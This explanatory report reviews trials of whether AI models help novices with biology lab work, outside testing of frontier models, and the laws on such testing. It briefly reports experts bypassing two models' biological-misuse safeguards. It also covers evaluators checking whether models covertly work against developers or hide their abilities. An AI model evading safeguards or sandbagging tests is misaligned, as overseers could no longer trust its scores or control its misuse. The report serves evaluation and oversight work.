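Since RAND's planning exercise of January 2024, independent groups have published three trials that compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. In two trials, the participants worked in a laboratory, and the models made little measurable difference. In the third, the participants worked on computers, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those without.

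### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, paid for it. One of the organisers wrote for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone took a four-hour course in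 using AI models before finding out which group they were in.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no teacher or instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The five tasks used harmless stand-ins and together imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

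Before the trial began, Active Site registered as its main question whether more people would complete all three core tasks if they could use models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the answer and several secondary results.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
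| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main question, the models made no detectable difference. They helped most clearly with growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, but even that result is only suggestive. Among all participants, the gap fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but Active Site tested several tasks separately without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which raises the chance that one of them looks significant by luck.

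Active Site also divided four of the five tasks into 22 steps, leaving out the first, a basic exercise in measuring liquids, and recorded how far each person got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the steps, and the internet group did better at the last step of the DNA task. So the models seem to have helped people get started and get further, without helping many more of them finish.

### What does the estimate of 1.42 rule out?

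Because few people finished the harder tasks, Active Site combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without AI. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

The interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so the trial rules out neither. It also includes 0.74, which would mean AI made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed. Active Site put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, which leaves about a one in seven chance that AI made no difference or made novices less likely to succeed.

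The interval is wide because few people succeeded at the harder tasks, and because five tasks are too few to show how much the benefit varies from one task to another. Active Site also chose this analysis after the trial, when it knew that completion rates were low. That gave the researchers more freedom than a registered analysis would have, though they tried four versions and got broadly similar pooled estimates. Even so, AI in mid-2025 probably multiplied a typical novice's chance of success on a task like these by no more than about 2.6, the upper end of the interval.

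The result for the whole sequence is weaker evidence than it looks. Active Site planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, but only about 6% of participants did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

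Modest gains on individual tasks can produce a larger relative gain in the chance of completing all of them. In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 40% chance of succeeding at each of three independent tasks, and so a 6.4% chance of succeeding at all three. If a model raises the chance at each task to 50%, the chance of succeeding at all three almost doubles, to 12.5%. In groups the size of Active Site's, about five people would succeed at all three without the model and ten with it, a difference the trial would probably have missed. However, there is no positive evidence that gains built up in this way. For the three core tasks together, the combined analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

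This trial had both distortions that Ho and Berg described in wet-lab trials. Active Site supplied the laboratory, simplified some tasks and let participants attempt each task separately, but it also limited participants to eight weeks of sessions and did not let them study at home.

In a companion study to the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish. According to METR, the result surprised most of them, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

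### Ten people at Los Alamos

The other independent wet-lab trial was a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Los Alamos paid for it, and OpenAI provided access to its models and some technical help. Five participants could use the internet and ChatGPT with the o1 model, while the other five had only the internet. Each had two attempts at a three-day procedure for getting harmless bacteria to produce a human protein.

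| | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

After two attempts, the groups differed by one person. Staff had also helped participants who got stuck, which would have hidden some of the effect of having a model. The results are consistent with either a real benefit or none, and the researchers did not claim more than that.

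The pilot is more useful as a record of how people worked. In early practice sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, which described buttons that weren't on the equipment. The text-based o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that researchers should aim for a detailed description of what goes wrong in this kind of study rather than statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since its step-by-step records were more informative than its main result. But a description of ten people could not have shown that the average benefit was modest, the finding that changed forecasters' minds.

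The two trials also had opposite problems with the difficulty of their tasks. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without AI finished, so there was little room for a model to improve on their results. At Active Site, the tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed, with or without a model. Both groups had tried out their tasks beforehand, and Active Site had also consulted experts, but its tasks were still much harder than expected.

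### Four times as accurate on a computer

Eight days after Active Site published its results, a second group reported much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer-based tasks. The lead researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Several others worked at SecureBio, which had built some of the question sets.

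Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and novices with models beat these experts on three. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and participants could use several at once and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

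*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives the accuracy behind the ratio as 5% without models and 17% with them. Even with models, novices got most answers wrong. Dividing 17 by 5 gives only 3.4, so the published ratio probably comes from a statistical adjustment.

Only ten of the 57 participants worked through the six question sets, which contained most of the questions. These ten had no science or engineering background, and they switched between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the two sets of longer tasks, and each usually completed only one task. Ten people answering many questions can show precisely how those ten perform, but they are a small sample of the novices who might misuse a model.

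The models on their own often scored higher than the novices who were using them. A participant who copied a model's answer would, on average, have matched its score, so the novices must have lost accuracy by asking the wrong things, choosing the wrong model or overruling good advice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not getting the best out of the models. This is evidence against using a model's own score to estimate what a novice could achieve with it. The benefit could also grow without any new model, as people learn to use existing ones.

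Unlike those in the Active Site trial, the participants used models with their safeguards on, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could have harmful uses. That figure is self-reported and reflects the safeguards in place in 2025.

### Why were the gains so much smaller in the laboratory?

The ratios differ partly because people without models did much better in the Active Site trial than on Zhang's questions. In the Active Site trial, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. On Zhang's questions, novices without models got so few answers right that the ratio could rise much further.

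Arithmetic can't explain the result for the whole sequence, because the internet group also started from a very low rate there. A 4.16-fold gain would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 27%, or 21 people instead of four. Active Site's trial would very likely have detected a gain that large, even with its limited sensitivity, so the models did help less with the laboratory work than with the questions.

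One reason is that the two studies gave novices different problems. Experts had written Zhang's questions in the right technical terms, and participants could paste them into a model. Participants at Active Site had a goal but had to work out what to ask and recognise bad answers, which is difficult without training. Using the models more did not seem to help, since the participants who used them most were no more likely than others to succeed at growing cells.

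Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants with models could send them photographs of their experiments, but 40% never did. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

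*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, interprets the two studies together as a sign that AI is breaking down the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That was a natural reading in March 2026, but it assumes that the novices at Active Site had good advice and failed because they could not carry it out. A closer look at the records in November showed that this was not true of many of them.

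### Was hands-on skill really the main barrier?

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the Active Site trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task because it begins with choices that people can make entirely on a computer, where a model should be most useful. In the original records, 60 of the 77 people with models had requested materials for this task, 56 of them the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as if 44 people had known what to do but failed at the laboratory work.

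*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. In their final attempts, which were what mattered, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used a method that could not work.

| Participants with models, DNA task | Original records | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
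| Had made choices that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those whose choices could work | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not finish, 31 had chosen the wrong materials and would have failed however skilled they were in the lab. Incorrect advice from the models, which the transcripts showed was frequent, explains much of this. The 31 failures are not an error rate for the models, though, because a participant could have ignored a correct answer or described the problem too vaguely to get one. The original paper had already noted that the models often got this task wrong, and that people with models chose the right materials about as often as people without them. The reanalysis added a count of how many failures began with the choice of materials.

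If all 60 had made workable choices and 41% of them had then finished, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. A better model could therefore have roughly doubled the success rate on this task without improving anyone's laboratory skills. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made good choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how many of the others would have failed for practical reasons.

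They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. These findings are good evidence that the advice has improved, but they don't show how many more novices would succeed. People would still have to follow the advice, and 17 of the 29 who had made workable choices in 2025 failed anyway. The analysis of those choices also didn't cover growing cells or producing the virus, where different obstacles may have mattered more.

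Nine days before the reanalysis, SecureBio argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. Mak also worked on the reanalysis. However, its counts come from participants' own notebooks, so they don't depend on that opinion, and RAND's researchers shared in the work.

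The trial also gives Jia and colleagues some support. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor or an AI model. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so laboratory work as a whole remained a serious obstacle for beginners with eight weeks to learn it.

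The evidence no longer supports treating hands-on skill as the main barrier in every task. Some of what looked like missing skill in the 2025 trial was bad advice from models, and newer models give less bad advice. This weakens OpenAI's 2024 argument that o1-preview fell short of High because a model can't replace laboratory skill.

### Why a trial can be out of date when it appears

Active Site's participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They gained access to GPT-5 for the last 16 days and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The reanalysis that changed the interpretation of the trial came more than fourteen months after the last session. The Los Alamos results appeared in December 2025, a year after OpenAI released the full version of o1.

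Several of these delays are hard to avoid. Researchers need approval from an ethics board, they have to recruit people who can attend for weeks, and the biology experiments can't be rushed. Results that might be sensitive need a security review before publication. According to METR, an AI company usually has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A trial like Active Site's cannot inform the decision to release a new model unless it has tested an earlier model that is similar enough.

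The trial's success rates for people without AI stay useful for longer, because they do not depend on the latest model. Before this trial, experts disagreed widely about how capable such novices were. Researchers can use the rates to choose tasks of suitable difficulty for later trials. The estimate of how much the models help goes out of date fastest, and the reanalysis suggests that it was already too low for the models of 2026.

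METR has published a proposal to run large trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, to check whether the quicker automated tests still predict what people can do. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap, and the organiser thought skilled staff were scarcer than money. The proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake after release, so it suits hosted models but not open-weight ones.

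### The industry's shared study

In September 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that technology companies were scrambling to reduce the threat of AI-driven bioterrorism. The leading companies have supported a shared wet-lab study, but it is probably not new. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that the Forum and Sentinel Bio were funding a large trial of whether AI could help non-experts with advanced laboratory work. According to the announcement, one group would have AI, another would have only the internet, and an advisory board would review the results before publication.

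These details match the Active Site trial, which lists both organisations among its funders. The only visible difference is that the announcement mentioned a single leading model, while Active Site offered its participants several. If they are the same study, it ended in August 2025 and its results have been public since February 2026. No results from a second joint study appear to be public.

Active Site's trial is probably also the large trial that Anthropic said in February 2026 it had supported, and whose results it called ambiguous. Someone counting wet-lab trials could easily count this one three times, as Active Site's, the industry's and Anthropic's.

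The funding raises a question of independence, because a finding of no significant uplift is welcome news for the AI companies in the Forum. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design or run the trial. But the funders had no authority over the design. Active Site also registered its main outcome in advance, kept assessors from knowing who was in which group, and had an independent statistician assign the participants. It lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial, but before anyone on the research team knew which results belonged to which group. These precautions make it unlikely that the companies shaped the result, and the small number of successes is a much bigger reason to doubt it.

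### No wet-lab trial with trained biologists

Both independent wet-lab trials used beginners. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled wet-lab trial in which trained biologists worked with and without a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have run controlled trials with biologists who hold doctorates, but those trials covered only written plans and answers.

The results from beginners may not apply to trained biologists. Biologists might benefit more from a model, because they can spot the kind of wrong advice that misled many of Active Site's participants and they know what to ask next. But they can already do routine laboratory work unaided, so a model might add little except on unfamiliar or very difficult problems. Those are the problems that matter for Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical thresholds, and evidence from novices cannot show how much a model helps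 biologists with them.

Such trials would be substantially harder to run. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and that success is harder to define for new work than for a known procedure. The research would also need closer oversight because of what it might reveal. The organiser therefore wanted researchers to start piloting designs in early 2026, before the need became urgent.

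A novice attacker might also use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or a robotic laboratory carry it out, a division of work that *From Protocol to Pipette* describes. The attacker would then need little of the manual skill that the participants at Active Site lacked, and the large gains in Zhang's computer-based study would become more relevant. OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory tested part of this arrangement, but it involved no novices and did not compare the results with what people could do without the model.

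## Who checks the laboratories' findings, and what does the law require?

Several outside groups test leading AI models for biological risk before release. They differ in how much they get to see, how long they have to test, and who writes up their findings. In the United States, they depend on the companies to grant them access, while European law comes closer to requiring an outside check.

| Tester | Example of biological work | Access | Who published the result |
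|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Attacks on ChatGPT agent's safeguards (2025) | Early versions, before launch | OpenAI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests of Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | One week | Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Ability and refusal tests of GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | About three weeks before release, partly with filters off | SecureBio |
| Deloitte | Planning trials and red teaming with Claude (2025) | Models without refusal training | Anthropic |

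A tester that can publish its own report can include results the company would have left out. In the other three cases, the company decided what to quote.

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside assessments of GPT-5 covered whether the model could plan feasible laboratory work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch. The assessors it named, besides the two government institutes, were METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, none of which specialises in biology.

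SecureBio specialises in biology, but it also writes many of the tests. Its Virology Capabilities Test is one of the three question sets that Ho and Berg found most often in the companies' own reports. If those questions measure the wrong thing, SecureBio's results and the company's could agree and both be misleading.

Outsiders can get access to open-weight models more easily. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments that include DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested with no company involvement. But if outsiders have to wait for the weights to be released, nobody can withdraw the model by the time they report their findings.

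### What governments have published

In late 2024, the US center, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its UK counterpart published a joint report that covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and biological abilities. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says the results showed significant shortcomings in both areas. With bioinformatics software, the model could match human experts on some research tasks.

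The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that novices with a language model were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible laboratory procedure in virology. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain, 4.16-fold, in accuracy on computer-based tasks. Both results measure work done before anyone enters a laboratory.

The institute also timed its own experts as they looked for a general way past two models' safeguards against biological misuse. They needed about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, which was released six months later. Safeguards had improved a great deal, but the experts still bypassed them both times. The institute did not name the models, so readers can't use these results to check any one company's claims.

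The US center has published less on biology. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models covered performance, cost, security and censorship, but not biological uplift. Most of what the public knows about either government's biological tests of named models comes from the companies' system cards.

### SecureBio's review of a risk report

Anthropic's risk reports cover safeguards as well as test scores, so they give outsiders more to check than a system card does. The February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the company's new policy, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

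A reviewer would need different evidence for each rating. For known weapons, Anthropic relied mainly on safeguards, including vetting customers who are exempt from its filters. Claude Sonnet 4 had lighter protections, and Anthropic relied partly on that model's weaker abilities. For novel weapons, the only measure in the report's summary was continued monitoring of the models' abilities. The low rating therefore depended on Anthropic being right that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced team.

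SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and the critique *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for the same kind of review for every major release. The assessor would see the unpublished data, get answers to follow-up questions and publish only a conclusion.

The critics cite SecureBio's review as a description of that arrangement, but they do not say how much of the data SecureBio received or whether it agreed with Anthropic's ratings. Their endorsement therefore supports the method but not the ratings.

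A reviewer with complete access can recalculate a trial's result, read the experts' ratings in full, and find out whether the company left out an awkward test. But the reviewer can't enlarge a small trial after it has ended or add a control group that nobody recruited. A private reviewer also can't supply information about state weapons programmes that Anthropic lacks.

METR's reviews of the same reports cover the risk that AI will automate research, not biological risk, but they show more clearly what a reviewer can add. For the February report, Anthropic showed METR redacted passages and a draft internal review, and answered questions in writing. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

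METR was less critical of the August report. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that a well-informed outsider disagreed about the threshold.

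Even when outside assessors can publish their conclusions, readers may not see enough of the evidence to follow the reasoning. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. In biology, a company would have a second reason to redact, because the evidence might help an attacker.

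### A lapse that Anthropic investigated itself

Testing a model can't reveal whether the company has switched its filters on everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure to do so. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed in the affected chats. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on work that could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

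Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, and its search supports that. But people read only 92 of the flagged conversations, about 8%, and the method would miss any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to recognise. An outside reviewer could have read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to estimate how many dangerous ones were missed. According to The Next Web, the trust that oversees Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not asked for one.

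### Do the embedded assessors cover biology?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. Biology is at most a small part of these arrangements.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six people from METR would get access like an employee's. METR will publish its results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. It mainly studies loss of control, the danger that an AI system will act against the people running it.

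Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR, which studies loss of control, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced four assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None has a brief that mentions biology.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
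|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training, and the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

OpenAI said the first assessments would "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That description does not cover a customer who misuses a released model to plan an attack. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models before release, but it is not one of the four.

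The assessors could still help with biology indirectly. OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6 Astra is below Critical depends on low scores, and Apollo's findings on whether OpenAI's models hide their abilities will affect how much the biological scores can be trusted.

Both Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the arrangement more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week stay.

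Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. These are reasonable terms for a first attempt, and a biological assessor could use them too.

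Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because risk also depends on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use. The paper is about loss of control, but Anthropic's contractor chats are a clear example of the same problem in biology.

### Days instead of weeks

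In July 2026, some testers told Axios that companies were giving them far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to a model, with capped use, so they couldn't finish large tests before release.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blamed the testers' dependence on the companies. Because access is voluntary, Chan said, "you have to stay on their good side". A tester who publishes a damaging report, or complains loudly about the schedule, may not get access to the next model. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* lists similar complaints about biological testing: access varies from one developer to the next, companies often decide what the tester may examine, and nothing obliges them to act on the findings.

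Chan and the other testers were talking mostly about cybersecurity, but limits on testers' use of a model matter in biology as well. If a model gives a dangerously useful answer in one attempt out of a hundred, a tester who can make only 50 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing one. With 500 attempts, the chance falls below 1%. An attacker with a paid account and several months can make thousands of attempts.

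Time limits also restrict which kinds of test are possible. An outsider with a week has time for little more than automated tests and perhaps a few days of red teaming.

No named company answered the complaints in the Axios article. The only response it records came from an unnamed developer, who was answering Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp. Canal had said that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The developer told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. This response doesn't address time or access.

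In April 2025, METR said it had had relatively little time to test o3. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI's fix to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests is better evidence in the company's favor than that denial.

### What the law requires

The US federal government does not require developers to test their models for biological uplift. President Biden's 2023 executive order made biological threats a focus of AI testing and set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). The Trump administration rescinded the order. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes American safeguards for frontier models as mostly voluntary. According to the news site Forkast, the White House framework of August 2026 leaves open-weight models out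 of federal security review.

The government can still intervene abruptly. When Anthropic released Fable to the public, officials worried that people would bypass its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. SecureBio writes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut the model down worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction but kept the right to reimpose it. SecureBio fears that officials would improvise in the same way in response to a biological danger, which is harder to measure.

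The binding duties come from the European Union and three American states.

| | Test for biological risk | Published policy | Incident reports | Outside check | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, but the developer chooses the methods | A summary where needed; the full version goes to regulators | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
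| California, SB 53 | None specified; the developer must summarise its own risk assessment | Yes | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | None specified | Yes | Within 72 hours | None required | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None specified | Yes | Yes | Annual independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

**European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and must give their evaluators adequate time and resources. The code mentions human uplift studies as one possible method, alongside question sets, red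 teaming and simulations. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess such risks. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise the results and say how far outsiders took part in the assessments. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about these risks.

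**New York and Illinois.** The payments news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York's law uses the same revenue threshold and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Illinois law is similar but also requires annual audits, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that it is the first state law to do so. Neither law is in force yet.

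The revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is unrelated to what a model can do. A start-up below it could release a very capable open-weight model without California requiring a full safety framework.

### Could a company lawfully stop running uplift trials?

In all four jurisdictions, probably yes. None of the laws prescribes an experiment that compares people with and without a model.

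The European rules come closest to preventing laboratories from stopping these tests. A company that stopped all biological testing of a model covered by the Act would almost certainly break the rules. A company that dropped only its human trials would have to show that its other methods were adequate for the risk. Regulators could dispute that, because automated tests can no longer rule out that leading models are dangerous, and only human trials measure uplift directly. The company could answer that it already assumes the model is dangerous and has appropriate safeguards. As of early December 2026, the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and it is uncertain how it would decide such a case.

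In California, whether a company must run uplift trials depends on what it has promised. If its framework says it will run one before every major release, it could be fined for skipping one. It could avoid this by amending the framework first, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. A framework that says only that the company may run such trials doesn't commit it to running any.

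This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Specific commitments are more useful to the public, but they expose companies to penalties that vague ones avoid. Anthropic's scaling policy no longer commits the company to particular biological tests. However, that policy may not be the legally binding text, because Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

The Illinois audits may not change this. If auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, and the framework doesn't promise an uplift trial, they will have no reason to report that the developer didn't run one.

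## What would a programme need for its risk judgements to be credible?

Neither European nor American law specifies how a laboratory must test for uplift, so the quality of a test depends mostly on the laboratory's own choices. Researchers have proposed standards for those choices, and together their proposals support nine requirements.

| Requirement | The mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| A stated threat and user group | Applying a finding about students to trained biologists |
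| A threshold fixed before the test | Moving the limit after seeing the score |
| A justified baseline | Making uplift look small by comparing a model with a strong rival |
| Adequate elicitation | Mistaking a badly used model for a weak one |
| Enough participants | Treating a trial too small to find an effect as evidence of no effect |
| Blind grading | Letting graders favour the result they expect |
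| A rule linking results to action | Explaining away an awkward result |
| Tests of the safeguards | Assuming that the filters work |
| Independent review | Relying on the company's reading of its own data |

### Naming the attacker and the limit

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) called for tests that establish, before release, whether a model makes a pandemic or harm on a similar scale meaningfully more likely. They argued that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is not enough, because the phrase is ambiguous and leaves too much out.

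To test for that, a laboratory has to say who the attacker is and where the model might help. A sample report by McCaslin and colleagues describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. That is specific enough for a reader to judge whether a trial's participants resemble the attackers the laboratory is worried about.

The laboratory should also set its threshold before it sees any results. Anthropic tightened one of its thresholds between two trials in 2025 and 2026, and readers could tell only because it had published both versions. Where a threshold would reveal something sensitive, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that government AI institutes keep a secure register where the laboratory would file its plan. Independent reviewers would check the method before the trial began, and auditors could later compare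 the plan with the result.

Vaccaro and colleagues would express the threshold as a ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the model has created a new ability. In a small trial of a hard task, this warning would often be false, because the comparison group may have no successes even if a few people can do the task unaided. A threshold is safer if it also specifies a difference in success rates.

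### Getting the best from people and models

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-only results show whether participants contribute anything or just pass on the model's answers.

Comparison groups without AI are increasingly hard to assemble. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees worried that AI tools are now in so much everyday software that participants in a comparison group may use them without permission. What counts as a normal set of tools also changes from year to year. Paskov and colleagues propose shared conventions for comparison groups, which would at least let readers compare studies.

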